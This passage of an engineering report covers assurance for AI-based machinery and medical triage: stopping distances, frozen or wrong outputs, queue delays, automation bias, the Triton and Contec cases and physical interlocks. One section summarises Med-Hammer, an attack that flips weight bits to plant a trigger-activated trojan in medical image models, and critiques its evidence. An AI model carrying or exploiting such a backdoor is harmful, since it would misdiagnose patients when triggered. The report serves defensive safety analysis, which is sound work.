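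Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. Zhao worries that reviewers who see only an *anquan* problem will ask whether the hazard analysis was complete and never request evidence about the signatures. English-speaking teams have two words but can make the same mistake if the safety engineers never see the list of threats. Failure rates and diagnostic coverage support a safety claim, but a security claim needs evidence that the team has considered the relevant threats and blocked the attack paths.

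Safety features can also create new routes for attack. Zhao mentions remote diagnosis, emergency maintenance passwords and update channels, all of which a loader might have. Zhao favours Johnson and Kelly's proposal that safety and security teams work separately but exchange information in an organised way. That would reduce the risk of each team assuming the other is dealing with the altered chip. Britain's National Protective Security Authority calls a safety case incomplete if it ignores the effects of security.

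The main objection to conditional claims is that nearly all the risk can lie in whether the condition holds. "Safe unless someone has tampered with it" may be true of every loader in the fleet, but it doesn't protect a worker standing behind the one with altered firmware. The manufacturer must therefore be able to check the condition, and there must be a defined response if the check fails, such as disabling reverse. The check also can't depend entirely on the computer it is checking, since GPUBreach and GPUThor gave the attacker control of the host.

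Other engineers prefer to keep a probability but bound it by asking how large c could be before the claim fails. If the two-channel loader must fail in fewer than one demand in 100,000, c has to stay below about 9 × 10⁻⁶. A single compromised loader in the fleet of 10,000 would exceed this limit if it went unnoticed for a year, but not if someone found it within about 33 days. The manufacturer can therefore tell that an annual inspection would be too slow without knowing how likely the attack is.

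Critics reply that no data support any value of c, and that attackers adapt to whatever the manufacturer does. Readers may also give an expert's guess the same weight as a beam measurement if both appear in the same table. Supporters of bounds answer that leaving c out of the calculation amounts to setting it to zero, which is surely too low. They are right, but that doesn't make any particular bound credible. The figure of 33 days also covers only one loader at a time and would be far too long after a malicious update to the whole fleet.

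The conditional claim is the most defensible of these treatments for the loader, and the manufacturer can use ratings to decide which parts of the condition need the strongest evidence. It can also use a bound to set inspection intervals, but it shouldn't add a guessed attack probability to a measured failure rate and present the sum as an integrity level.

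## From a wrong computation to an injury: heavy machinery

For every image, the vision computer in the illustrated loader sends the brake controller a short message that either gives the distance to the nearest person or reports that the way is clear. As long as that computer can't command the engine or steering, a flipped bit or altered firmware inside it can injure a worker only through these messages. They may stop, arrive late, repeat old information or contain a believable mistake. Whether somebody gets hurt depends largely on how long the loader keeps moving after that happens.

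### How far the loader travels before it stops

So far the loader's assurance case has covered reversing at up to 10 km/h. Suppose the manufacturer wants to raise the limit to 20 km/h, and the brakes slow the machine at 3 m/s², an invented figure. The distance it needs is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A speed of 20 km/h is 5.6 m/s, so braking alone takes about 5.1 metres. The 0.2 seconds that the computer normally needs for an image add 1.1 metres, for a total of about 6.25 metres. If the model first detects a person at 8 metres, the loader stops 1.75 metres short.

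If the output stays frozen for one more second, the loader travels another 5.6 metres before braking and needs 11.8 metres in total to stop. The brakes come on only 1.3 metres before the collision, so the loader hits the person at about 17 km/h.

The same formula gives the longest delay after which the loader can still stop in time. This delay, counted from the first image that shows the person, is 0.51 seconds at 20 km/h and 2.4 seconds at 10 km/h, so doubling the speed removes almost four-fifths of the available time.

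At an open-pit mine, a driverless haul truck detected a water cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time, according to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* from WorkSafe WA, the safety regulator in Western Australia. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries. The mine had added an intersection to the trucks' control system without marking it on the ground, so the driver didn't expect the truck to turn.

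### Four kinds of failed output

The table applies the formula to a person who first appears 8 metres behind the loader when it is travelling at 20 km/h. The loader has the protections already in its assurance case: a 500-millisecond time limit, a checksum of the weights every minute and a test on reference images at each service.

| Output | What the loader does | What detects the failure | Delay before braking | Distance to standstill |
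|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Brakes | – | 0.2 s | 6.25 m |
| None | Brakes when the time limit expires | The time limit | 0.5 s | 7.9 m |
| Late, but within the limit | Brakes late | Nothing | Up to 0.5 s | Up to 7.9 m |
| Frozen for one second | Drives on, then brakes | Nothing | 1.2 s | 11.8 m |
| Plausible but wrong | Drives on | Possibly the checksum or the service test | Until the error ends | Depends on the error |

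If the computer crashes, the loader stops 8 centimetres from the person. That is too close, because the formula leaves out the time real brakes need to build up pressure. A delay of a tenth of a second would add 56 centimetres to the stopping distance. With the same hardware, the time limit was comfortable at 10 km/h but is too long at 20 km/h.

Delays in the output can grow steadily. Suppose the cameras deliver ten images a second, but an overheated chip has slowed itself down and can process only nine. If the unprocessed images wait in a queue, the results fall another 0.1 seconds behind every second. After a minute, the loader would be reacting to what was behind it just over six seconds earlier. The brake controller detects the delay within about three seconds if it measures the time limit from when the camera took the image. If it measures only the gap between messages, it will never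 raise an alarm, because a message still arrives every 0.11 seconds.

Frozen output also arrives on time. One program may have stalled after writing "clear" into memory, while another keeps sending that value to the brakes. Or the camera's image buffer may have stopped refreshing, so the model keeps analysing the same picture. The checksum still passes because the weights are intact. A driver might notice that the picture on the cab's screen has frozen, but probably not within half a second. The loader's case has no entry for this failure and needs one, such as a counter that the camera adds to each image and the brake controller checks.

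Plausible but wrong output is the hardest to catch, and how long it lasts depends on the cause. A neutron may corrupt only one image, while a changed weight that ECC fails to correct can persist until the next checksum, up to a minute later. A defective multiplier might go unnoticed until the next service or longer, and firmware that someone has altered to pass the checks might never be detected.

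A wrong result can also end an emergency stop too early. Caterpillar's braking system gives control back to the operator once the danger zone is clear. In a loader that worked this way, a single image wrongly classified as clear could release the brakes while someone was still in the danger zone, unless the designers required several clear images in a row.

### Why average accuracy matters less here

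Suppose one model misses a person in one image out of 100 and a better model misses one in 1,000. With healthy hardware, three misses in a row delay braking by 0.3 seconds, and the loader still barely stops in time. Four in a row would lead to a collision at about 6 km/h. The weaker model would miss four in a row once in 100 million times if the misses were independent, but they aren't, because someone crouching in poor light is hard to detect in every image. Accuracy matters a great deal for such people. If the output freezes for a second, however, the better model has no advantage, because neither model's new detections reach the brakes.

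The calculation of accidental errors included every undetected error that could hide a person. Many of these would affect only one image, and the manufacturer could fairly leave out some of them if it can show how long they last. It can't leave out all of them, because if someone steps out from behind a pile of gravel 6.5 metres away, the loader has 25 centimetres to spare, and losing one image uses up 56 centimetres.

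### From the chip to the brakes

The survey by Feng and colleagues follows faults in robots, drones and road vehicles that use AI, from the electronics to the machine's movement. They find the main risk in the connections between components, where one part relies on another's output to have a certain meaning, timing or physical effect. For example, a disturbed clock can put cameras and motion sensors out of step, so that the model combines a new measurement with an old image. The next program accepts the result if it has the right format and a believable value. The machine may then continue operating on what they call a "coherent but false state", in which its decisions follow logically from wrong information.

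A small fault can grow as it passes through the data, the control decisions, the timing or the feedback from the machine's own movement. Feedback is easy to overlook on a loader. If the loader fails to brake for a person 8 metres away, the person may soon be too close to the rear of the machine for the camera to see. The computer could then recover completely and correctly report that it detects nobody.

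The survey includes experiments directly relevant to the loader's time limit, in which small delays in perception, planning or control made machines deviate from their intended behaviour without triggering their fail-safe mechanisms. In other work, manipulated inputs caused the planning software to fail even though the usual accuracy scores stayed high, which is another reason not to rely on an average.

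Faults can also enter after the AI has finished its computation. Someone with control of a motor's low-level controller can override a correct collision-avoidance command. One attack on industrial robots, CORMAND2, changed what the robot did while the monitoring system continued to show normal data. The assurance case therefore needs to cover the loader's brake controller separately, because even a perfect vision computer can't stop the machine if the brake controller doesn't carry out its commands. Feng and colleagues draw mostly on published experiments and give no failure rates, so a manufacturer can use the survey to look for hazards but not to calculate how often they will occur.

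### When stopping is dangerous

EU law accepts a stop command as the response to a failed protective device, and this is usually right for a loader on dry, level ground. On a road that descends one metre in ten, gravity offsets about a third of the loader's braking, which increases its braking distance at 20 km/h from 5.1 to 7.6 metres.

On a slippery road, the machine may not stop where it should. The Government of British Columbia (2025) recorded an empty driverless haul truck that spun roughly 110 degrees while travelling at only about 21 km/h. Another slid about 90 metres into the oncoming lane in December, according to a later summary from the Government of British Columbia (2025). These summaries give each incident a sentence or two and don't explain why the trucks lost their grip, though an entry for late November in the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable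 Incidents* (2025) mentions snow.

A crane's load can keep moving after the crane stops. If the trolley is moving at 1 m/s and stops abruptly, a load on 10 metres of cable swings about a metre further. It could strike someone standing just beyond the intended stopping point. Feng and colleagues add that a robot may drop a heavy payload if a joint lock releases or a brake engages unexpectedly.

In a convoy, a false alarm in one machine endangers the one behind it. If the illustrated loader brakes for a person who isn't there, a driver following at 20 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react will travel 8.3 metres before starting to slow down. With equally good brakes, the second vehicle will hit the loader if the gap was shorter than that.

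When a whole fleet stops, people have to go and restart it. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a mine where two driverless trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed. The two trucks still had a connection, but they stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the control system keeps trucks out of a safety zone around any such vehicle. The mine sent two operators to recover the trucks by hand, in the mistaken belief that no truck in the area could resume driving by itself.

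While the operators were preparing to board, colleagues deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles, which removed the safety zone. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off, following their previous instructions. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. WorkSafe WA noted that the trucks had not detected a person about to board. The operators had missed the indicator lights that showed the trucks' mode, and earlier communication problems may have made them less wary.

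The trucks had stopped as designed, but a stationary truck was not necessarily safe to approach. The regulator advised mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. The same applies to a loader that stops because its vision computer has crashed. If the computer restarts by itself after 30 seconds, a mechanic may already be standing behind the machine. McDermid and colleagues think the safety case should cover responses to failures such as lost communications. They expect responding to be harder when nobody is present to manage the failure, though at this mine the danger arose when people arrived to do so.

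### The Triton attack on a safety system

In 2017 attackers altered the safety system of a refinery, which E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* identifies as Petro Rabigh in Saudi Arabia. The plant worked with sulphur, which can explode if staff don't control it properly, according to Fortune (2022). Safety controllers in such a plant monitor the process rather than run it, and shut it down when conditions become dangerous, much as the loader's person detection backs up the driver.

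The malware, usually known as Triton, changed the firmware in the memory of Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), from the US government's industrial security team, ICS-CERT, explains that the malware let the attackers read and alter the controllers' memory and run their own code. An indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers wanted the safety system to operate unsafely while it appeared to work normally, which in the loader would mean plausible but wrong output.

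The plan failed because the malware caused a fault, and the safety system carried out two automatic emergency shutdowns. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the safe shutdown to a failed check of the controller's code. After the shutdowns, the company investigated and found the malware.

This is good evidence for designing safety controllers to shut down when a check fails, but weaker evidence that they can resist an attack. ICS-CERT suspected that the malware had bugs and saw no reason to think its creators had left them unfixed. Such controllers often have several main processors and diagnose their own faults, but these features mainly protect against accidental failures. So a manufacturer that adds a certified safety controller to its loader still has to show who can change the controller's firmware.

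ICS-CERT also pointed out that a degraded safety system doesn't by itself make a working process go wrong, and people are harmed if the process also goes wrong. The illustrated loader has some of this protection, because a driver may see the worker even if the cameras have failed. A driverless machine loses it if one computer both chooses the route and detects people, since a single compromise could then send the machine towards someone and suppress the alarm. Triton didn't involve AI, but AI makes such a design tempting because the same images can be used for both tasks.

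### Accidents with driverless trucks

No public investigation has traced an injury around heavy machinery to compromised AI hardware. In the recent accidents with driverless haul trucks, investigators have either found other causes or not yet published a cause.

The accident closest to a computing failure happened at the Centinela copper mine in Chile on 12 November 2026, when a driverless Caterpillar truck lost its communication link and then went over a drop. Nobody was injured. Chile's mining regulator confirmed the accident, but nobody has yet established that the lost link caused the fall, according to Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta* (2026). Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* reports that the remote operator could no longer steer or brake. Losing remote control would not by itself explain the fall,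 because such a truck is supposed to stop on its own when it loses its signal, although the newspaper notes that stopping is harder on a slope or near the edge of a pit. Even if the inquiry finds that the lost link caused the fall, that would be a communications failure, and the chips that run the truck's software could have worked correctly.

In August 2025, a workers' union at Escondida, also in Chile, reported that one driverless truck had collided with a mechanical shovel and another had overturned a week earlier (Reuters, *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, 2025). The union mentioned no injuries. The mine's owner, BHP, disputed the timing and told Reuters that one of the accidents had happened in March. It also said that the collision with the shovel had put nobody in danger and that its investigation was still open. The union has often criticized BHP, and neither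 side gave a technical cause.

Other events clearly began with people or procedures. In October 2025 a worker in British Columbia entered an active autonomous zone without the proper lockout, according to the Government of British Columbia (2025). An unauthorised vehicle also entered an active autonomous zone a few weeks later. Two driverless trucks collided at the Jimblebar mine in Western Australia some years ago, apparently because of the state of the road and not the control system, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*.

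This record provides little information about rare hardware errors. Restarting the computer can erase a bit flip, and an investigator who finds that the road was wet may have no reason to examine the memory. Mines also keep people away from driverless trucks, whereas loaders often work near people.

The number of trucks is also still modest. Komatsu, one of the main suppliers, commissioned its 1,000th in April 2026, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. If each ran for an assumed 6,000 hours a year, they would run for six million hours in total. At the loader's estimated rate of 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous errors per hour, they would have five or six such errors a year, most of them when nobody was in the truck's path. A fleet could therefore go years without a known injury even if its hardware had more than nine times the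 error rate that the loader's case allows.

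## From a wrong computation to a patient: medical diagnosis

The CT tool in this example never touches the patient, so a wrong result does harm only by delaying or misleading the people who provide treatment, whereas a loader that fails to detect a worker can hit that person within two seconds. For example, a bit flip in the server's memory while the model processes a scan with a large bleed could push the score below the threshold. The software would then leave the scan in the ordinary queue while flagged scans move ahead of it. A radiologist would eventually open the scan and probably see the bleed, but the patient would have lost time. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, early diagnosis directly affects neurosurgical assessment, intensive-care planning and the reversal of blood-thinning drugs.

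### How long an unflagged patient waits

The FDA has cleared at least 12 tools for detecting brain bleeds. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues built a mathematical model of the reading queue. In their model, the radiologist reads unflagged scans only when no flagged scan is waiting.

Suppose one radiologist needs an average of 10 minutes per scan (T) and is busy 80% of the time (ρ = 0.8). The tool flags 18% of scans, so flagged scans take up 14.4% of the radiologist's time (ρ₁ = 0.144). These figures are invented. If scans arrive at random, reading times follow an exponential distribution and the radiologist always finishes the current scan first, the average waits are:

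- Without the tool: ρT ÷ (1 − ρ) = 40 minutes
- Flagged scans: ρT ÷ (1 − ρ₁) = 9 minutes
- Unflagged scans: ρT ÷ ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)) = 47 minutes

The flipped bit therefore makes the patient wait about 37 minutes longer than with a working tool. The wait is also 7 minutes longer than if the hospital had never bought the tool, because other scans have moved ahead. If the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, the wait is 190 minutes without the tool, 11 minutes with a working tool and 229 minutes with the flipped bit, so the fault adds more than three and a half hours compared with a working tool. This agrees with Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), who found in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* that triage tools save the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. A fault can also delay patients the most in those departments.

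False alarms can also delay treatment. A fault that flagged every scan would return all patients to the 40-minute wait. Many hospitals have several triage tools, and Mastrianni and colleagues found that patients whom one tool had falsely flagged for blocked arteries were moved ahead of patients whom a second tool had correctly flagged for bleeding. A fault in one company's product can therefore harm patients who depend on another company's product.

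In real hospitals, the measured time savings from triage tools vary widely. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which triage tools shortened reporting of brain bleeds by an average of only 4.3 minutes. Across all conditions, tools that reordered the queue cut reporting time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for tools that only sent a notification. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. The maker of the CT tool can't give one figure for the harm from a missed flag, because most of that harm depends on the hospital's queue.

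### Three uses of the same result

| Use | Effect of a false "no bleed" | Who or what can still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a queue | The scan waits its ordinary turn | The radiologist who reads it later |
| Assisting a reader | The radiologist sees the wrong result beside the scan | The same radiologist, if the result isn't persuasive |
| Reporting without a reader | The patient's record says "normal" | Worsening symptoms or a later scan |

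When the tool only sorts the queue, the assurance case relies on a radiologist to read every scan soon enough and to find what the tool missed. But radiologists also miss bleeds. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency examinations, 176 of which showed a bleed. The AI tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and a second radiologist had also missed eight of those. The first radiologist therefore missed at least 13.6% of the bleeds, so the assurance case can't treat the radiologist as a perfect check.

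A hardware fault may cause a model to miss different cases than it would when working correctly. If corrupted weights lower every score, the tool could miss a large bleed that it would normally flag. A radiologist is more likely to notice a large bleed, but the patient may be less able to wait.

If no clinician reads the exam, the AI's wrong result becomes the diagnosis. Vara's breast-screening AI already reports normal exams without a reader, and a woman whose cancer it missed might not be screened again for two years or more. The manufacturer of such a tool can't count on a clinician to catch hardware errors, so the computer needs much stronger protection against them.

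### How often clinicians follow a wrong result

If the radiologist sees the tool's result, the value of the human check depends on how often people abandon a correct judgement because the tool disagrees. Measured rates of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, range from about one case in ten to more than half.

The highest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

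A randomized trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found much less harm. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings by pathologists, and the trial recorded harm from adopting the wrong output in 12 of those 120 (10%).

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, obtained a result between these two. They gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answers with citations. In 48 decisions the physician was initially right and the model wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them. This happened in 15 of 23 decisions when at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when none did. The assistance still raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, so average accuracy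 can improve even when a tool leads some physicians to abandon correct answers.

Two other experiments suggest that trainees are particularly vulnerable to wrong AI output. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-ray images lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, who are doctors in specialist training, on breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate, which a study that checked only the diagnosis would have missed.

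None of these experiments involved faulty hardware or CT scans of the head. In the mammogram experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which no hospital would tolerate for long. But if a tool worked well for two years and then developed a memory fault, its users would have learned to trust it, as the participants in that experiment had. A manufacturer that wants to count the radiologist as a safeguard should show radiologists deliberately wrong outputs from its own tool and measure what they do. Without that measurement, the pathology trial's figure of one in ten is an optimistic assumption.

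### Hidden behaviour in medical image models

An attacker may prefer a model that works normally for almost every patient. *Hammering the Diagnosis* (Latibari, Nazari and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer-design conference ICCD, proposed such an attack, called Med-Hammer. Bit flips give the model a hidden behaviour that is triggered by a particular mark in an image. The paper calls this a neural trojan, which, unlike a hardware trojan, sits in the model's weights.

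The researchers trained MobileViT, a small image model, to classify pictures of skin lesions. They then flipped four bits in each of five weights in its last layer, which lowered its accuracy from 91.73% to 86.83%. When they added a small white square to the corner of every test image, the model put 82.51% of the images in the attacker's chosen class. For a second model, Swin Transformer, the flips lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points, and the model put 92.56% of the images with the square in the chosen class.

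The paper's abstract gives 82.51% and 92.56% as success rates, but its results table lists both as accuracy. The paper also doesn't report how often an untampered model would have chosen the same class for images with the white square. If most of the test images belonged to that class, an untampered model would have scored high too. The results on other medical images are more suggestive. On a set of small chest X-rays, the flips barely changed accuracy, but adding the square reduced it from 94.24% to 13.89%. The researchers would still need to test an untampered model on images with the square to prove that the flips caused the drop.

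The models ran on real Nvidia A100 GPUs, but the researchers chose the bits and flipped them in software, and they describe no physical Rowhammer attack. An attacker would need weak memory cells in 20 exact places, including four within each 32-bit weight. The strongest published attack on graphics memory produced three flips that close together in only two cases. Med-Hammer therefore shows what a model might do if someone flipped those bits, but not whether an attacker could flip them in hardware.

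The abstract also describes flips that activate a trojan already present in the model. In the experiments, the flips created the hidden behaviour in a clean model and the white square activated it. In both cases, the model must already have the hidden behaviour when it receives the marked scan, and the attacker must get the mark into the scan.

The illustrated CT tool checks its weights before each scan, which should catch such flips unless the attacker also controls the server. The test on 200 reference scans is weaker protection, because a loss of 0.4 percentage points is less than one scan in 200 and none of the reference scans would contain the attacker's mark. An eight-bit version of MobileViT lost only 0.38 points after the flips, which the researchers present as a sign of resilience. But they don't report whether the hidden behaviour survived, and an attacker would want a tampered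 model to stay accurate.

### How many patients a fault affects before anyone notices

Hospitals could also monitor how many scans the tool flags. Suppose the illustrated CT tool processes 100 scans a day, 10 of them with bleeding. It detects 90% of the bleeds and raises false alarms on 10% of the other scans, so it flags 9 + 9 = 18 scans a day. If a fault halves its sensitivity to 45%, it flags 4.5 + 9 = 13.5 a day on average.

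The number of flags varies from day to day even when the tool works. With exactly 10 bleeds every day, the standard deviation, a measure of this spread, is:

√(10 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

The drop of 4.5 flags is one and a half standard deviations, so a single low day is weak evidence of a fault. Averaging over n days divides the standard deviation by √n. If the hospital raises an alarm at three standard deviations, the expected drop reaches that level when 4.5 = 3 × 3 ÷ √n, which gives four days. In that time about 18 additional bleeds go unflagged. Even after four days, the chance of an alarm is only about 50%, because the observed average is about as likely to fall above the limit as below it.

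In practice, the number of patients varies from day to day. If arrivals are random, as in the FDA researchers' queue model, the daily spread rises to about 4.2. Detection then takes eight days, and about 36 additional bleeds go unflagged. In a hospital half the size, detection takes twice as long, but the same number of patients are affected.

Comparing the flags with the radiologists' final reports would be much faster. Radiologists would find about one unflagged bleed on a normal day and five or six after the fault, which should stand out on the first day. This works only if a radiologist reads every scan and isn't swayed by the missing flag. An attacker who controlled the server could keep the total number of flags at 18 by adding false alarms, but would find it harder to hide bleeds that appear in the radiologists' reports.

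If the attacker targets one patient, both methods fail. The tool flags 17 scans instead of 18, and radiologists find one more unflagged bleed in a week that would have had several anyway. More data will not strengthen that signal. Only the check of the weights before the scan and the radiologist who eventually reads it still protect the patient.

### The Contec patient monitor

Hospitals have already had to deal with equipment whose firmware they couldn't trust. One example is the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and other vital signs. It contains no AI, but it is a useful test case for the assumption that a device runs the firmware somebody assessed.

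*Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in January 2025, describes a hidden function in a patient monitor. All three firmware versions CISA examined could connect to a fixed internet address belonging to a university, download files and overwrite the monitor's own software. The function didn't check where the files came from or record what it had replaced. CISA considered it very unlikely to be an ordinary update mechanism. The monitor also sent patient data to the same address after start-up. Contec supplied two versions meant to fix the problem for testing, but the more recent one still contained the backdoor.

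The security company Claroty disagreed about the motive, concluding in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* that Contec had most likely produced a very insecure design rather than a backdoor. Its researchers bought a monitor, removed the memory chip and read the firmware. They found the supposedly hidden address printed in the manuals, which told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring server. They could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was booting.

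Claroty's explanation fits the manuals better, though a printed address doesn't prove what the designers intended. Both sides agree that the function is dangerous. Claroty had already used it in 2022 to take over a monitor and display false vital signs. CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* warns that an attacker could exploit all vulnerable monitors on a shared network at once. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) reported no known incidents, injuries or deaths.

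Either explanation defeats the assurance case's claim that the monitor runs only assessed firmware, but what the hospital does next depends on which is true. If Contec installed the function deliberately, the hospital can no longer accept the company's statements and updates as evidence, and should suspect its other products. If it was a design mistake, the company's statements may be honest, but its development process needs a closer look, and another company with similar practices could make the same mistake. Some hospitals may not have known they were affected, because other companies sold the monitor under their own names.

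The patch that Contec eventually released in July 2025 removed all networking, so staff could read vital signs only at the bedside. This made the monitor safer, but hospitals that had relied on a central nursing station to watch patients lost that protection. Older devices remain a concern, and in May 2026 US senator Cotton (2026) asked FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made devices cleared before 29 March 2023.

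### When the diagnostic system is unavailable

As the patch illustrates, switching off a medical system takes away something patients need, a difficulty that seldom arises with the loader. In the queue example, patients with bleeding wait an average of 13 minutes when the CT tool works, including those whose bleeding it misses. The average rises to 29 minutes if the fault halves the tool's sensitivity, and to 40 if the hospital switches the tool off. On waiting time alone, the hospital would do better to leave the faulty tool running.

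That comparison holds only if the staff know how bad the fault is and the radiologists ignore the missing flags. Staff who have just discovered altered firmware don't know how bad the damage is or whether the attacker can reach other systems from the server. Switching off is then the sensible choice, provided somebody takes over the sorting. Emergency doctors could, for example, phone the radiologist about patients with suspected bleeding.

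A failure of the server that delivers the images is far worse, because radiologists can't read any scans from their workstations. In the queue example, where a scan arrives every 12.5 minutes on average, a three-hour outage creates a backlog of about 14 scans. The radiologist can read six an hour, but nearly five new ones arrive each hour, so clearing the backlog takes about 12 hours. A patient scanned just after the restart would wait nearly two and a half hours in an unsorted queue. The triage tool is most valuable at that moment, so a hospital should restore it together with the image server.

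If the scanner is down, the hospital may have to send patients elsewhere. The LA Times article *The Life-or-Death Stakes of Medical Device Cybersecurity* reports that compromised devices can delay critical procedures and force ambulances to divert, and that ransomware attacks on healthcare rose by 30% in 2025. The article doesn't give the number of patients harmed, so an assurance case can't take a rate of harm from it. The maker of the CT tool can still state how long the tool may be unavailable and what the hospital must do in the meantime, and the hospital can rehearse those steps before an attack or a power supply failure makes them necessary.

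## Designing the system so that one compromised computer cannot cause harm

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and some of them died. Its predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were built by adding a computer to machines that already worked without one. The Therac-20 kept both independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to physically prevent the machine from operating in a dangerous state. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that for the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied more on software for safety and chose not to duplicate all of the hardware protection.

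After the Therac-25 accidents, the Therac-20's software turned out to have related faults, but its hardware interlocks had kept them from injuring anyone. Accident records seldom allow such a close comparison between a machine with independent protection and one without it. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 had counted random hardware errors but left out programming mistakes. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

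Thirty years later, Leveson's *The Therac-25* reported that software still often replaced hardware interlocks and backups, and often controlled those that remained. An interlock controlled by the computer it guards offers little protection if that computer is compromised. The designs below are ordered from least to most trust in the AI computer.

| Protection | Assumptions it removes | Assumptions it adds | Main cost |
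|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interlock or limit | All those about the AI computer, for the harm it prevents | The limit works and the AI computer can't change it | Slower work |
| Monitor channel on separate hardware | All those about the AI computer, within the monitor's range | The monitor's sensor and firmware are sound, and the two channels fail independently | Another sensor and controller; needless stops |
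| Two diverse AI channels | Either computer alone is correct | The models and chips fail on different occasions | A second model and chip; more false alarms |
| Safety island on the AI chip | The main processors run on time and within their limits | The island is isolated from the rest of the chip | A specialised chip |
| Checks inside the computation | Weights and arithmetic are free of the errors the checks can catch | The processor that runs the checks is sound | Some speed and memory |

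### Limits that the AI computer cannot change

The simplest protection for the illustrated loader is a limiter in the transmission that has no data connection to the vision computer. If the limiter holds the reversing speed to 10 km/h, the loader can stop for a person 8 metres away as long as braking begins within 2.4 seconds. At 5 km/h, braking can begin as late as 5.5 seconds, which gives an attentive driver time to react even if the vision computer detects nothing. But the lower speed slows the work, because a loader reverses all day and each 15-metre reverse would take 11 seconds instead of 5.

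A pressure-sensitive bumper wired directly to the brakes could provide a last safeguard. With the brakes assumed earlier, a loader travelling at 5 km/h needs about 46 centimetres to stop after contact, including a tenth of a second for the brakes to build up pressure, so a soft bumper half a metre deep would be enough. At 10 km/h the bumper would have to be nearly 1.6 metres deep, which is impractical.

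The CT tool does not control a machine that could be braked, but the hospital can limit how long a scan may wait. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* tested such a limit in a simulation of about a million chest X-rays, based on data from a hospital in Hamburg. The most urgent finding was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung.

| Pneumothorax, minutes until the report | Average | Longest |
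|---|---|---|
| Read in order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 |
| Sorted by AI | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| Sorted by AI, with a waiting limit | 38.5 | 979 |

AI sorting made the longest wait worse because the model missed some cases and sent them to the back of the queue. With the limit on waiting time, any X-ray that had waited too long moved to the front. This removed most of the extra delay and made the average patient with pneumothorax wait three minutes longer. When the model was adjusted to miss 5% of pneumothorax cases instead of 18%, the longest wait rose to 1,293 minutes. The limit can't be very short, or almost every X-ray becomes urgent.

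A limit of this kind also works against an attacker if it runs in the reading-list software, with its own clock, and not on the AI server. In the earlier queue example, if an attacker flagged every scan except one patient's, that patient would wait 200 minutes on average, compared with 40 minutes without the tool. A one-hour limit would reduce the average to less than 90 minutes.

### A monitor for the loader

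A monitor channel lets the loader keep its speed of 10 km/h without relying on the driver. A rear radar and a small controller brake the loader if anything is closer than its stopping distance. If the radar takes 0.2 seconds to respond and the brakes another 0.1, that distance is 2.1 metres. A monitor that brakes at 3 metres would stop the loader almost 90 centimetres short of the object. Engineers can check every line of a program this simple, and it doesn't need to recognise a person.

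Bloomfield and Rushby favour such monitors but warn that every protection brings its own hazards, as a fire suppression system does when it fails. The radar might miss someone lying on the ground, or somebody might alter the controller's firmware, as the Triton attackers did at the refinery. The monitor should therefore have its own power supply and update procedure, and the vision computer should be unable to write to it.

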